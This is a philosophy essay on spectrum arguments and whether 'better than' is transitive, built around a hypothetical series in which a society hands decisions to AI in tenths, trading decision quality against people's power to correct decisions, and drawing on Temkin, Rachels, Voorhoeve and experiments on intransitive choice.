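# Spectrum arguments and the transitivity of "better than" in step-by-step delegation to AI

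## The puzzle: ten improvements that end in a worse state

A spectrum argument in moral philosophy starts from a series of options, each slightly different from the one before, usually because it trades slightly less of one good thing for more of another. Each step seems to be an improvement (or, in some versions, a worsening), but together these judgments lead to a conclusion about the first and last options that seems false. Such arguments interest philosophers because they challenge an assumption most people never question, that "better than" is transitive. This means that an option which is better than another is also better than everything the other one is better than. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, who have pressed this challenge hardest, worked mainly with examples involving pains, illnesses and populations. A society that hands its decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) a few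 at a time could produce a series with the same structure.

### The delegation series

Imagine a society in eleven possible states, S0 to S10. In S0 people make all the important decisions, such as who gets a hospital bed, which bridges to repair and whom to release on parole. In S1 AI makes one tenth of them, in S2 two tenths, and so on up to S10, where AI makes them all. Decision quality, meaning how well the decisions turn out for the people they affect, starts at 50 points and rises by 5 with each handover. Correction power, meaning people's ability to see, contest and reverse the decisions that govern them, starts at 100 points and falls by 10 with each handover.

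| State | Share of important decisions made by AI | Decision quality | Correction power |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | none | 50 | 100 |
| S1 | one tenth | 55 | 90 |
| S2 | two tenths | 60 | 80 |
| S5 | half | 75 | 50 |
| S10 | all | 100 | 0 |

The numbers are invented for illustration, and a point in one column may not be worth the same as a point in the other.

Suppose that in the first handover, AI takes over the allocation of hospital beds and similar work. Fewer patients wait, fewer mistakes occur, and people keep nine tenths of their power to object when something goes wrong. That looks like a good exchange, and the second handover repeats it. In S10, every decision is excellent, but nobody can learn the reasons for it, challenge it or undo it. Many people would rather live with the mediocre decisions of S0.

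People will disagree about whether S10 is worse than S0, depending on why they think correction power matters. If it matters only as a means to good decisions, then a decision quality of 100 already includes everything correction power is good for, and S10 is the best state in the series. S10 is worse than S0 only if correction power also matters in some other way, perhaps for its own sake or as insurance in case the decisions stop being good. If it does, the following four claims are all attractive, but they cannot all be true.

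1. The series is finite: ten handovers lead from S0 to S10.
2. Each state after S0 is better, all things considered, than the state before it.
3. S10 is worse, all things considered, than S0.
4. "Better than, all things considered" is transitive.

One state is better than another "all things considered" if it is better once we give every relevant consideration its due weight. A state can be better in one respect, such as the speed of its hospitals, or better for one party, such as the firm that saves on wages, without being better all things considered.

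Our list follows the pattern of Pummer's (2017) list in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, which concerns a series of pains that grow milder but longer. The first claim in our list matters because Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve, as *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* recounts, objected that the arguments of Rachels and Temkin resemble Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. If the steps can keep shrinking, the series may have no last step and never reach its far end. Handovers of one tenth each avoid this problem, because ten of them complete the series.

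### Why the four claims conflict

Transitivity is easiest to see in small choices. Hot coffee is better than lukewarm coffee, which is better than none, so hot coffee seems bound to be better than none (Muñoz, 2022, *Sources of transitivity*). People also rely on the principle without noticing. *Rethinking the Good* (Temkin, 2014), an article with the same title as his 2012 book, describes a buyer choosing among seven cars. The buyer drives two, drops the worse one, compares the better one with a third, and continues until one is left, after six comparisons. Dropping a car for good makes sense only if no later car could be worse than the dropped car yet better than the one that beat it, which transitivity guarantees.

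The conflict also depends on asymmetry, the principle that if A is better than B, then B is not better than A. One car can have the better engine and the other the better seats, but they cannot each be better than the other all things considered. In *Rethinking the Good*, a review of Temkin's book, Kraut is willing to doubt transitivity but finds it hard to believe that asymmetry has exceptions.

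S1 is better than S0 and S2 is better than S1, so by transitivity S2 is better than S0. S3 is better than S2, so S3 is also better than S0. Continuing in this way, nine applications of transitivity show that S10 is better than S0. But according to Claim 3, S0 is better than S10, and by asymmetry both cannot be true.

Someone who keeps the first three claims therefore accepts a betterness cycle, a series in which each item is better than the one before it, yet the first is better than the last. A cycle involves more than a failure of transitivity, because it requires S0 to be better than S10. Transitivity would fail if S10 were simply *not better* than S0, which could be true even if neither were better, for example because they are equally good.

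Cycles are common enough among relations other than "better than". In a league of three baseball teams, A might always beat B, B always beat C, and C always beat A. Dice can do something similar. Temkin gave an example, which Muñoz repeats, of three dice with these faces:

- A: 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2
- B: 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2
- C: 6, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3

Over many rolls, A beats B more often than it loses (by 6 to 5), B does the same against C (14 to 13), and C does the same against A (6 to 5). This is not paradoxical, because "usually beats" need not be transitive. Whether "better than" can also cycle is a separate question. Temkin's most everyday example of a possible cycle is a choice he once faced between no fireplace, a fireplace for $800, and a double-sided one for $1,100 that would also warm the study. The second side seemed worth the extra $300, and the plain fireplace seemed worth $800, but $1,100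 seemed too much to pay for any fireplace. Kraut reasonably replies that Temkin did not know how often he would sit by the fire, and that ordinary uncertainty explains his circular judgments better than a cycle in the values themselves does.

There is another way to bring out the conflict, and it shows more clearly what one would have to give up. Suppose that each state has a single fixed score, v, for how good it is all things considered, and that one state is better than another exactly when its score is higher. Then

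v(S10) − v(S0) = [v(S1) − v(S0)] + [v(S2) − v(S1)] + … + [v(S10) − v(S9)].

The scores in the middle cancel, since each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Every bracket is positive by claim 2, so the sum is positive and S10 scores higher than S0.

Giving correction power more weight in the sum cannot make ten improvements end in a worse state. Suppose a point of correction power is worth w points of decision quality. Each handover then changes the score by 5 − 10w, and all ten together change it by 50 − 100w. If w is below one half, every handover is an improvement and S10 is the best state. If w is above one half, every handover is a change for the worse, and if w is exactly one half, the score stays the same throughout.

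Letting the weight vary doesn't help either. If correction power becomes more valuable as it runs out, its loss might subtract one point at the first handover, two at the second, and so on up to ten at the tenth. The total loss is then 55 points against a gain in decision quality of 50, so S10 ends five points below S0, as claim 3 requires. But the fifth handover brings no net gain, and each later one is a net loss, so the score peaks at S4 and S5. This may well be the most natural picture of the series, but it contradicts claim 2.

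The demonstration does depend on each option having a single fixed score. Muñoz separates three assumptions behind this: that the better option is the one with the higher value, that an option's value stays the same whatever it is compared with, and that values are ordered the way numbers are. Temkin gets a cycle by relaxing the second. Muñoz shows that relaxing the third can also produce one, if each option has several fixed scores and the rule for combining them isn't addition. Anyone who wants to keep claims 1 to 3 has to show that one of these departures is plausible.

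### Spectrum arguments and sorites arguments

Philosophers tend to distrust long chains of small steps, and a common first reaction to the delegation series is that it must be an old trick, the sorites argument, which applies a vague word across many tiny steps until it reaches an absurd conclusion. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, gives an example. A thousand people stand in a line, the first 2.5 metres in height and each of the others a millimetre shorter than the one before. The first person is tall, and one millimetre cannot make the difference between being tall and not being tall, so the last person, at about 1.5 metres, is tall as well. Most philosophers trace this absurd conclusion to the vagueness of "tall", though they disagree about how vagueness produces it.

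One could build a sorites argument out of delegation: S0 is a self-governing society, and handing over one decision in a million cannot stop a society from being self-governing, so S10 is self-governing. This argument applies one vague adjective along one dimension and doesn't rank the states as better or worse. The delegation series uses a comparative, "better than", and trades two dimensions against each other. A sorites argument also depends on each step making no difference, whereas according to claim 2, each step is an improvement. Rachels drew this contrast in his doctoral dissertation, *Hedonic Value* (1998), to defend his own examples. The contrast shows that the two kinds of argument are distinct, but not that vagueness is harmless in the second kind. "Better than" may be vague too, and Thomas argues that this is often the most natural diagnosis.

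The delegation series is also easier to resist than the standard spectrum arguments because its compensation has a ceiling. In Pummer's version, claim 2 requires only that, for any pain, there is *some* much longer duration at which a slightly milder pain would be worse. If twice as long is not enough, the duration can be five or a thousand times as long. Decision quality, however, stops at 100, and each handover adds only five points, including the tenth, which uses up the last of people's correction power. Claim 2 therefore has to be stronger here, because it requires this fixed gain to be enough every time. The closest of Temkin's own examples may be one about political freedom, which Kraut reports. At each step, the loss of freedom for each person is slightly smaller but more people suffer it, and their number can grow as large as the argument needs.

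### Where the two halves of the puzzle come from

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, was arguably the first to explore such series seriously. His best-known result, the Repugnant Conclusion, ranks an enormous population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one whose members flourish. Parfit never used these arguments against transitivity, but Temkin (1987) did in *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox*, arguing from Parfit's assumptions against the transitivity of "better than". That article prompted Rachels to develop, in 1993, what Temkin credits as the first spectrum argument against transitivity. Rachels (1998) published a version in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, and Temkin's 2012 book gives at least half its length to arguments of this type. Rachels concludes that "better than" is not transitive. Temkin once agreed but now considers that claim too strong,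 and holds that the arguments show that some very plausible premise has to go, without saying which.

The other half of the puzzle comes from recent writing on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI incrementally replaces people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes firms and governments that delegate because AI decides better and faster than people do, in an economy whose prosperity could hide the loss of influence. Several papers from 2026 explicitly contrast individual delegations with their combined effect. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes local and "often rational" delegations that accumulate and compound. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes individual decisions that may be reasonable but together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions,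 which comes close to a loss of correction power. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions which treat human judgment as a costly bottleneck will find each further delegation rational. None of these descriptions amounts to claim 2, because a handover can be rational for the institution that makes it without being better, all things considered, for the society it belongs to.

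No one appears to have used the AI case to challenge the transitivity of "better than". *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (2026) comes closest, with a result about a team of one human and one AI. The human ranks three options A, B, C and the AI ranks them C, B, A. Each ranking is transitive, but because the authority to act passes back and forth between the two, the team's choices can violate transitivity. This result concerns who decides when, and doesn't settle whether any of the outcomes is better than another. The delegation series therefore combines two literatures that have so far developed separately, taking its logical form from work on spectrum arguments and the content of its steps from work on delegation to AI.

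## What people judge about such series, and how far to trust it

The delegation series is puzzling only if each handover is an improvement and S10 is worse than S0. Philosophers have argued about judgments like these mainly by considering a series of pains, and psychologists have tested something similar with gambles.

### The pain spectrum

The standard example comes from Rachels. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, sets it out as 26 outcomes:

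- A: one year of excruciating agony
- B: two years of slightly milder pain
- C: four years of pain slightly milder than in B
- and so on, down to
- Z: 2^25 years of a pain as mild as the discomfort of a hangnail

Twenty-five doublings take the duration from one year to 33,554,432 years. Nebel assumes that all 26 lives are equally long and contain nothing good or bad apart from the pain, perhaps because the person is unconscious the rest of the time. To many people, A seems better than B, B better than C, and so on down to Z, yet Z seems better than A. The delegation series has the same structure, except that each step seems to make things better rather than worse.

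Temkin asks his audiences two questions. The first is whether it would be better, for you or someone you love, to suffer a certain pain for a certain time, or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone picks the shorter, more intense pain. He then describes two very long lives. One contains fifteen mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of torture, after which a pill erases all memory of it. The other contains sixteen bites a month and no torture. Nearly everyone prefers the life with the extra bite, however long the two lives last. At a 2012 lecture, everyone in an audience of about forty agreed on the first question, and all but one agreed on the second. Temkin estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked have answered each question this way.

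If the estimate is right, at least 90% of those who heard both questions gave both of the usual answers, since fewer than 5% dissented on either. The conflict would then be within individual people's judgments, not between two camps. But Temkin estimated the figure from memory, and his lecture audiences voted in front of each other. He reports that many in the 2012 audience were dumbstruck when one person voted for the torture. The first question also doesn't specify an intensity or duration. Temkin counts this as a strength because the answer then seems to hold generally, but it also means that someone who raises a hand has probably pictured one or two serious pains, not the step from 17 million years of a very mild pain to 34 million years of an even milder one. The votes show that many people readily make both judgments, but not that anyone would stand by all 25 comparisons after going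 through them one at a time.

There is better evidence on a related question, about helping different people. Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden used a questionnaire to study conflicts between the worst-off person and many better-off people. Their paper *The tyranny puzzle in social preferences* (2015) reports that a majority rejected giving the worst-off absolute priority, and that a majority also rejected sacrificing the worst-off for small benefits to many others. Yet according to *Vaulting Intuition*, Voorhoeve's 2013 review of Temkin's book, the 2010 version of the study found that only a minority held both of the views that together produce a cycle. Both reports can be true, because two majorities of 60% can overlap by as little as 20% of people. They also suggest that the conflict may be less widespread than Temkin's audiences make it look, at least when the choice concerns several people.

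### Quality against number

Temkin turns the two answers into general principles, which he calls Standard Views. According to the First Standard View, a more intense pain is generally better than a less intense one that lasts longer, if the difference in intensity is small enough and the difference in duration is large enough. According to the Second Standard View, a pain intense enough to damage a person's life is generally worse than a pain of almost any duration that is too mild to affect that life much.

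Both principles also have versions about numbers of people. Suppose a doctor can either cure one young person of a fatal illness or cure a larger group of people of quadriplegia. If the group is large enough, curing the quadriplegia seems better. Curing an even larger group of something slightly less serious seems better still, and so on, down to curing an enormous number of headaches. But most philosophers who discuss such cases would save the one life rather than cure any number of headaches.

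People roughly multiply intensity by duration when they follow the First Standard View, but refuse to when they follow the Second. Temkin thinks both views may be right, because what matters in comparing A with B may differ from what matters in comparing A with Z. He calls this idea the Essentially Comparative View, but he hasn't settled on it as the solution, and compares himself to a juggler who keeps catching one fragile ball by letting go of another.

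Voorhoeve objects that no contradiction follows from the principles as Temkin words them. "Virtually any" duration might not include 33 million years, so someone could accept both principles and still think Z worse than A. To get a contradiction, Temkin needs an unqualified claim, such as that saving one young person's life is better than curing *any* number of headaches. This objection doesn't affect the delegation series, because the table of states fixes how much people gain and lose at each handover, and claims 2 and 3 contain no vague phrases.

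### Doubts about vast numbers

One way to save transitivity is to reject the judgment about the two ends of the series. Pummer lists McTaggart, Norcross, Broome and Huemer among those who think our intuitions about such enormous numbers are unreliable. A person can feel only so much horror, so 33 million years of discomfort does not feel a thousand times as bad as 33 thousand years, whether or not it is. Voorhoeve also cites psychological research by Slovic and colleagues, which found that people undervalue saving large numbers of others from harm.

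Suppose that agony is 10,000 times as intense as a hangnail, and that intensity falls by the same proportion at every step. Nobody knows the real figure, if there is one. Each step then lowers the intensity by about 31% and doubles the duration, so the total pain (intensity times duration) rises every time, and Z contains over 3,300 times as much as A. Perhaps Z really is worse, and people fail to see this because they can't grasp how long 33 million years is.

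Temkin replies that hardly anyone accepts what follows from simply adding up goods and bads, for instance that an innocent person's years of agony and slow, lonely death could be justified if enough other people each got one lick of a lollipop. He thinks we care about how well-being is distributed and what it does to people's lives, as well as how much of it there is. This may be true, but the lollipop example also depends on a vast number, so it won't persuade a reader who distrusts intuitions about vast numbers. Temkin also points out that spectrum arguments don't need impossibly long lives, because the mild pains can be spread across many people living at the same time, though this requires a huge population instead.

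A third reply, which Voorhoeve quotes from Temkin's book, is meant to avoid vast numbers. A man of 5 feet 2 inches is very short and a man of 6 feet 4 inches is very tall, yet seven steps of two inches lead from one to the other. If seven similarly small steps led from torture to a mosquito bite, with the duration doubling each time, the final comparison would be between one year of torture and 128 years of mosquito-bite discomfort, a length of time a person can imagine. But as Voorhoeve says, Temkin gives no reason to think that pain works like height in this respect. If agony is 10,000 times as intense as the mildest pain, each of the seven steps would have to cut the intensity by about 73%. That is not a slight difference, and many people would gladly accept a pain that lasted twice as long if it were only about a quarter as bad. Shortening the series therefore makes the judgment about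 its two ends easier to trust, but it also makes it harder to accept that each step is a change for the worse.

This kind of doubt doesn't apply to the delegation series as it stands, because no number in it exceeds 100. Anyone who thinks S10 is worse than S0 may be wrong, but not because the numbers are too big to imagine.

### Doubts about small differences

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2006), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, question the comparisons between neighbours. They discuss Warren Quinn's puzzle of the "self-torturer", whom they call Alice. She wears a machine that gives her a continuous electric current, set by a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she may turn the dial up one notch for $10,000, but she can never turn it back. One notch makes at most a very slight difference to her comfort and $10,000 is a lot of money, so every turn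 looks worthwhile. At notch 1,000 she is in such pain that she would give back all $10 million to return to zero.

On their account Alice is following a shortcut that Tversky and Rubinstein have described. In Rubinstein's version, a person choosing between two options that differ in pain and money goes through three stages:

1. If one option has both less pain and more money, choose it.
2. If the options are similar in one respect only, ignore that respect and decide by the other.
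3. If neither stage settles the matter, decide in some other way.

Moving from notch 10 to notch 11 might raise the chance that Alice feels slight discomfort at any given moment from 18% to 19%. She finds the pain similar and the money different, so she ignores the pain and turns the dial. She does the same at each of the thousand steps. But when she compares notch 0 with notch 1,000, neither the pain nor the money is similar, and she chooses based on the pain.

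Voorhoeve and Binmore think the shortcut does no harm in most situations, and it spares Alice from asking whether $10,000 is worth a little extra discomfort. In a series like this one, however, they think she should compare every notch with one distant baseline. Suppose she would need $60,000 to make staying at notch 0 as attractive as moving to notch 11, but would pay up to $50,000 to avoid moving from notch 0 to notch 749. Then notch 11 is better than notch 749. This method gives every notch a number, so it can't produce a cycle. A defender of Temkin could reply that the method therefore assumes what is in dispute, namely that an option's value doesn't depend on what it is compared with. Voorhoeve and Binmore's partial answer is that Alice can repeat the exercise from another baseline, such as notch 1,000, and see whether she gets the same order. If she doesn't, she has to work out which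 of her judgments to trust. They expect her to reach a consistent order eventually, but Temkin need not share that expectation.

Voorhoeve (2007), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample to the acyclicity*, applied the same explanation to the pain spectrum. Neighbouring pains are similar in intensity, so people comparing them attend to duration. A and Z differ so much in intensity that people attend mostly to that, and studies of painful episodes have found that people give duration little weight unless something draws their attention to it. Voorhoeve concludes that we should be suspicious of these preferences because one or more biases may have produced them, but he doesn't say which preference is mistaken.

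Temkin finds this incredible. He thinks that Voorhoeve, given a real choice, would surely not prefer four years of pain at −596 to two years at −597. Voorhoeve has a good answer. If the pain eases by one unit each time the duration doubles, the duration exceeds the age of the universe after 33 doublings, when the pain has eased only from −597 to −564 and is still far from mild. To fit the series into anything like a human life, the drops in intensity must be much larger, and then it is no longer obvious that the shorter pain is better every time.

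Still, explaining how people might come to make a judgment does not show that the judgment is false. Similarity undermines the case for a cycle only if people really do judge this way, and we have to look at experiments to find out whether they do.

### Experiments with gambles

The classic experiment is Amos Tversky's from 1969, which *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. Tversky used five simple lotteries. From each lottery to the next, the chance of winning rose by 1/24, from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell slightly. He expected some people to ignore a difference of 1/24 and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better odds when comparing the first lottery with the last. Eighteen students took a preliminary test, and the eight who showed this pattern came back for the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, each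 of them chose between the lotteries in each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, and they ended each session by playing one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

People don't always choose the same way twice, so Tversky looked at what each person chose most of the time. A transitive person who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, should also pick A over C at least half the time. Five of the eight people violated this condition by a statistically significant margin. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found an error in the statistics, and on their corrected test only one of the eight violated it significantly.

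*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) raises a deeper objection. In its example, a student meets his adviser three times a week, and the adviser chooses where. Two thirds of the time, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. Her majority choices form a cycle, but her preferences never do, because she teaches in a different building each day and always picks whichever place is closer.

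To catch a real violation one needs a condition that no mixture of transitive preferences can break. Suppose someone prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Both preferences must then hold together at least 80% of the time, and on those occasions a transitive person prefers A to C. In general, writing P(A over B) for the proportion of the time that the person picks A over B,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

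The adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this condition to Tversky's data, only one of the eight students violated it significantly. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened undergraduates. Each made 818 choices across three sets of lotteries: Tversky's, with prizes adjusted for inflation ($22.40 to $28), a second set with cash prizes, and a third with prizes like coffees and film rentals. One participant violated the condition significantly in both sets of cash lotteries, and nobody did in the third set.

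Failing to reject transitivity does not show that an intransitive account fits worse, so the question remained open. Ranyard and colleagues compared transitive and intransitive accounts directly, using the data from Tversky's experiment and four replications. These had 116 participants in all, though data were missing for 26 whom two of the studies had screened out. For 41 people they found strong evidence for a model that predicts cycles in majority choices, and for 27 they found similar evidence for a model that breaks the stricter condition above. Even in the 2011 replication, they found strong support for majority cycles in 4 of the 18 undergraduates. It seems that a sizeable minority of people do choose in cycles when they face lotteries built to produce them.

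The result supports the similarity explanation less than one might expect. Ranyard and colleagues tested two ways a cycle could arise. In one, people ignore any difference below some threshold. In the other, they weigh every difference in odds against the difference in prizes, but a difference twice as large need not count exactly twice as much. The weighing model did better for 31 of the 41 people and the threshold model for 4, with 6 undecided. So most of the people whose choices formed a cycle don't seem to have ignored any differences.

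Other experiments have found much less intransitivity. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) measured each participant's attitudes and then designed choices to lead that participant into a cycle, but saw only a few cycles. Schmidt and Stolpe, in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, had people evaluate states of health, which comes closer to the pain spectrum, and found no substantial or systematic departures from transitivity. No experiment seems to have taken people through a whole spectrum of pains or populations, pair by pair.

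These results may not apply directly to Temkin's question. Only a minority of people choose in cycles among the lotteries, whereas almost everyone in Temkin's audiences gives both of the answers that lead to a cycle. Voorhoeve and Binmore mention that Tversky's students typically thought they had made a mistake when they learned that they had chosen in a cycle. Temkin says that people's judgments about pains, by contrast, are very hard to change. If he is right, those judgments are more than slips of attention, though people can also be stubborn about errors.

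### The same rules applied to delegation

Both models can be tried on the delegation series. Under the threshold model, someone might compare two states by correction power if they differ in it by more than 10 points, and by decision quality otherwise. S0 and S1 differ by 10 points, so quality decides and S1 wins. S2 beats S1 for the same reason. But S0 and S2 differ by 20 points, so correction power decides and S0 beats S2, which makes a cycle of only three states. With a threshold of 50, the first state that S0 beats is S6.

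| Comparison | Gap in correction power | Winner if threshold is 10 | Winner if threshold is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 and S1 | 10 | S1 | S1 |
| S0 and S2 | 20 | S0 | S2 |
| S0 and S5 | 50 | S0 | S5 |
| S0 and S6 | 60 | S0 | S0 |
| S0 and S10 | 100 | S0 | S0 |

Any threshold from 10 up to just below 100 produces a cycle in which every state is worse than some other. S0 to S9 are each worse than the next state, and S10 is worse than S0. Below 10, correction power always determines which state is better, so S0 is the best. At 100, quality always determines it, so S10 is the best.

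The weighing model gives a similar result without ignoring anything. Suppose gains in quality count at face value, but a gap in correction power counts as its square divided by 50. One handover then brings a gain of 5 and a loss of 2, so each state beats the one before it. Two handovers bring a gain of 10 and a loss of 8, so S2 beats S0. Three bring a gain of 15 and a loss of 18, so S0 beats S3. The cycle is possible because the weight of a loss depends on how far apart the two compared states are. If correction power simply became more valuable as it ran out, every state would have a fixed score and there could be no cycle. Someone who believes in real betterness cycles could accept the model as a correct account of value, while Voorhoeve and Binmore would treat it as a reason to revise one's preferences.

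Under Rubinstein's procedure, people would ignore correction power in the delegation series only if the two options at a handover were similar in correction power but not in quality. At the first handover quality rises from 50 to 55 and correction power falls from 100 to 90, a change of one tenth in each case, so the numbers don't make the gain more noticeable than the loss. Something else would have to, perhaps that patients notice a shorter wait at once but find out that they can't appeal only when they want to. The later handovers fit the explanation even less well. If people judge similarity by proportion, as they sometimes do, then 100 and 90 are similar, but 20 and 10 are not, and 10 and 0 certainly are not. The similarity explanation therefore casts some doubt on the judgment that the early handovers are improvements, but it doesn't explain why anyone would judge the last few to be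 improvements.

### Can the gains keep growing?

Duration, unlike decision quality, can grow as much as the argument needs. Pummer finds it very implausible to resist the steps by claiming that beyond some point extra time hardly makes a pain worse, since a vastly longer pain would surely be vastly worse, at least with respect to duration. Voorhoeve doubts that a person can have a self-interested concern for an existence much longer than an ordinary lifetime, because someone who changes as much as people do may not remain the same person for that long. If so, the one-person series does have a limit on duration, and only the version with many people avoids it.

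Decision quality has a ceiling even without a philosophical theory to justify one, because a hospital, for example, can't allocate its beds better than perfectly. If someone finds the last five points too little, nobody can offer them more. If better decisions are all that AI has to give, claim 2 probably fails somewhere in the later part of the series, and the delegation series doesn't threaten transitivity.

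Other gains might keep growing. Better decisions could make people richer and healthier, and could benefit more of them for longer, with no obvious limit. In a second version of the series, each handover also brings enough extra prosperity to make up for the correction power it gives up. Claim 2 is now far easier to believe, but claim 3 is much more demanding because it has to hold however much prosperity the ten handovers have brought. This amounts to the Second Standard View with correction power in place of freedom from torture. If the losses again grow from 1 point to 10, and each gain is one point larger than the matching loss, the gains add up to 65 points and the losses to 55. Anyone who gives each state a fixed score will conclude that S10 is better than S0, and denying this requires rejecting the idea that the gains and losses can be added.

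Some people will refuse, perhaps because they think no standard of living could make up for having no say at all, just as no number of headaches seems to outweigh a life. But this judgment is less secure than the one about torture. If everyone in S10 lived for a thousand years in perfect health, deciding whether it was still worse than S0 would mean weighing a benefit far beyond anything people have experienced. The doubts about vast numbers therefore apply to this series, although they did not apply to the original one.

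The two series also end differently. The pain spectrum stops at a hangnail, which is still a pain, so every step replaces one pain with a slightly milder one. The last handover removes the little correction power people have left, along with any chance of finding out that the promised prosperity isn't real or doing something about it. It is hard to describe that step as another small difference. The series could stop at S9 instead, where people keep a tenth of their original power to object and decisions are nearly twice as good as in S0, but then fewer people would probably feel sure that the end is worse than the beginning.

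## Theories of value that would allow a cycle

People whose judgments form a cycle may simply be mistaken. For the cycle to be real, S10 must actually be worse than S0 even though every handover was an improvement. This is impossible if each state has a single fixed score. That leaves the two alternatives already mentioned. Temkin lets a state's value vary with what we compare it to, and Muñoz gives each state several fixed scores.

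### Value that depends only on the outcome

Temkin calls the idea behind fixed scores the Internal Aspects View. On this view, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. To judge S5, one would weigh how well its decisions turn out, how much power people have to correct them, how just it is and so on, without considering any other state. These considerations may interact. For example, good decisions might be worth less to people who can't contest them. Temkin assumes that the result will still be a number, such as 1,013 units of goodness, or a range, such as 1,003 to 1,023, if there is no exact answer.

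The Internal Aspects View makes "better than" transitive because numbers on a single line are ordered transitively. Ranking options by these numbers also means that how A compares with B can't depend on whether a third option is available, and that if A and B are equally good, they must compare in the same way with everything else. So someone who thinks that S3 and S4 are equally good, but that only S3 is better than S0, has given up the Internal Aspects View, even if they don't believe in any cycle.

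Temkin concludes that whether "better than" is transitive depends on the structure of value, and that the meaning of the words can't settle it. It is transitive if the Internal Aspects View is true, but if that view is false, the answer depends on what replaces it.

### Value that depends on the comparison

Temkin's alternative is the Essentially Comparative View, which holds that the factors relevant to judging an outcome, or their weight, can depend on which outcome it is compared with. Kraut's review of Temkin's book illustrates this with three baseball teams that might beat each other in a cycle. A outpitches B, B outbats C, and C uses statistics to plan its games against A. If what matters is pitching between A and B, batting between B and C, and strategy between C and A, then A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

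Kraut argues that such shifts cannot undermine asymmetry, because whether A is better than B and whether B is better than A both concern the same pair, so the same standards apply. In *Reply to Horta*, Temkin agrees that "better than" is asymmetric on either view.

*Essentially Comparative Concepts* (Dancy, 2005) gives a plausible example of an outcome whose value depends on something outside it. The explorer Wilfred Thesiger crossed the Empty Quarter of Arabia by camel when no car could make the journey. He wrote that if he could have gone by car, using a camel would have turned the venture into a stunt. The heat, the thirst and the route would have been the same, but the journey would have been worth less because he could have driven. Dancy, who rejects most of Temkin's examples, accepts that this attitude is rational. The example doesn't produce a cycle, which requires at least three options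 and considerations that change in the right way from one comparison to the next.

### The mere addition case

Temkin's best-known example uses three populations that Parfit described. The invented numbers below show how well off each person is. The two groups are the same size, and everyone who exists has a life worth living.

| Population | Original people | Extra people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | do not exist |
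| A+ | 101 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 80 |

In Parfit's version, the original people are as well off in A+ as in A, and the only difference is the "mere addition" of the extra people. Giving the original people one more point in A+ turns a failure of transitivity into a full cycle. Temkin also considers this kind of variation.

The cycle requires a principle about which people count. Temkin's Narrow Person-Affecting View develops Jan Narveson's idea that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. On this view, the people who will exist whatever we choose should be as well off as possible. People whose existence depends on our choice count only if we harm them. We harm them if they exist in the outcome we choose but would have been better off in another available outcome. As Bosco (2020) summarises the view in *Defending the transitivity of “better than” in the face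 of axiological relativity*, the better outcome is the one with less comparative harm.

One way to make this exact is to add up how far each person falls short of the best they could have had in any available outcome in which they exist. The next table shows this calculation for one original person and one extra person, who represent the two groups.

| Available outcomes | Shortfall in A | Shortfall in A+ | Shortfall in B | Ranking |
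|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A+ | 1 | 0 | – | A+ is better |
| A+ and B | – | 30 | 21 | B is better |
| A and B | 0 | – | 20 | A is better |
| All three | 1 | 30 | 21 | A, then B, then A+ |

In the first three rows, A+ is better than A, B is better than A+, and A is better than B. The extra people exist in both A+ and B, so their gain of 30 counts, and it outweighs the original people's loss of 21. But they don't exist in A, so when we compare A with B, their good lives in B can't make up for what the original people lose.

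How convincing the cycle is depends on the person-affecting principle. Temkin supports this principle with a case in which infinitely many people have lives worse than nothing. In the first outcome their levels of well-being are −1, −2, −3 and so on, and in the second they are −11, −12, −13 and so on. The first outcome seems better. But suppose that everyone in the second outcome would also exist in the first and be ten points worse off there, with the person at −11 moving to −21, and so on. Now the second outcome seems better, although the levels in both are unchanged. Temkin concludes that it can matter who is at which level. However, his argument depends on the population being infinite. With a finite number of people, if everyone from one outcome is worse off in the other and anyone added there has a life worse than nothing, the total there must be lower, which we can see from the levels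 alone.

Dancy thinks the narrow reading is optional. Caring about how people fare could mean caring about the rises and falls in their lives within each outcome. We could then score each outcome separately, and transitivity would hold. Bosco discusses a cycle of three outcomes. Each contains two of Tom, Dick and Harry, and one of the two is better off than the other. On the narrow view, each outcome is better than one of the others because somebody who exists in both is better off in it. Bosco sees no good reason for these rankings, since the outcomes differ only in who has which life, and would call all three equally good.

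These objections are strong, but the narrow view can explain why a consideration matters in some comparisons but not others. If the extra people don't exist in A, they can't be better or worse off in B than in A. Anyone defending a cycle in the delegation series needs a comparable explanation.

### Does self-government count only between the ends?

A defender of the cycle could say that self-government counts when we compare S0 with S10, because they differ in who rules, but not when we compare neighbouring states, because handing over a tenth of the decisions only changes who does some of the work.

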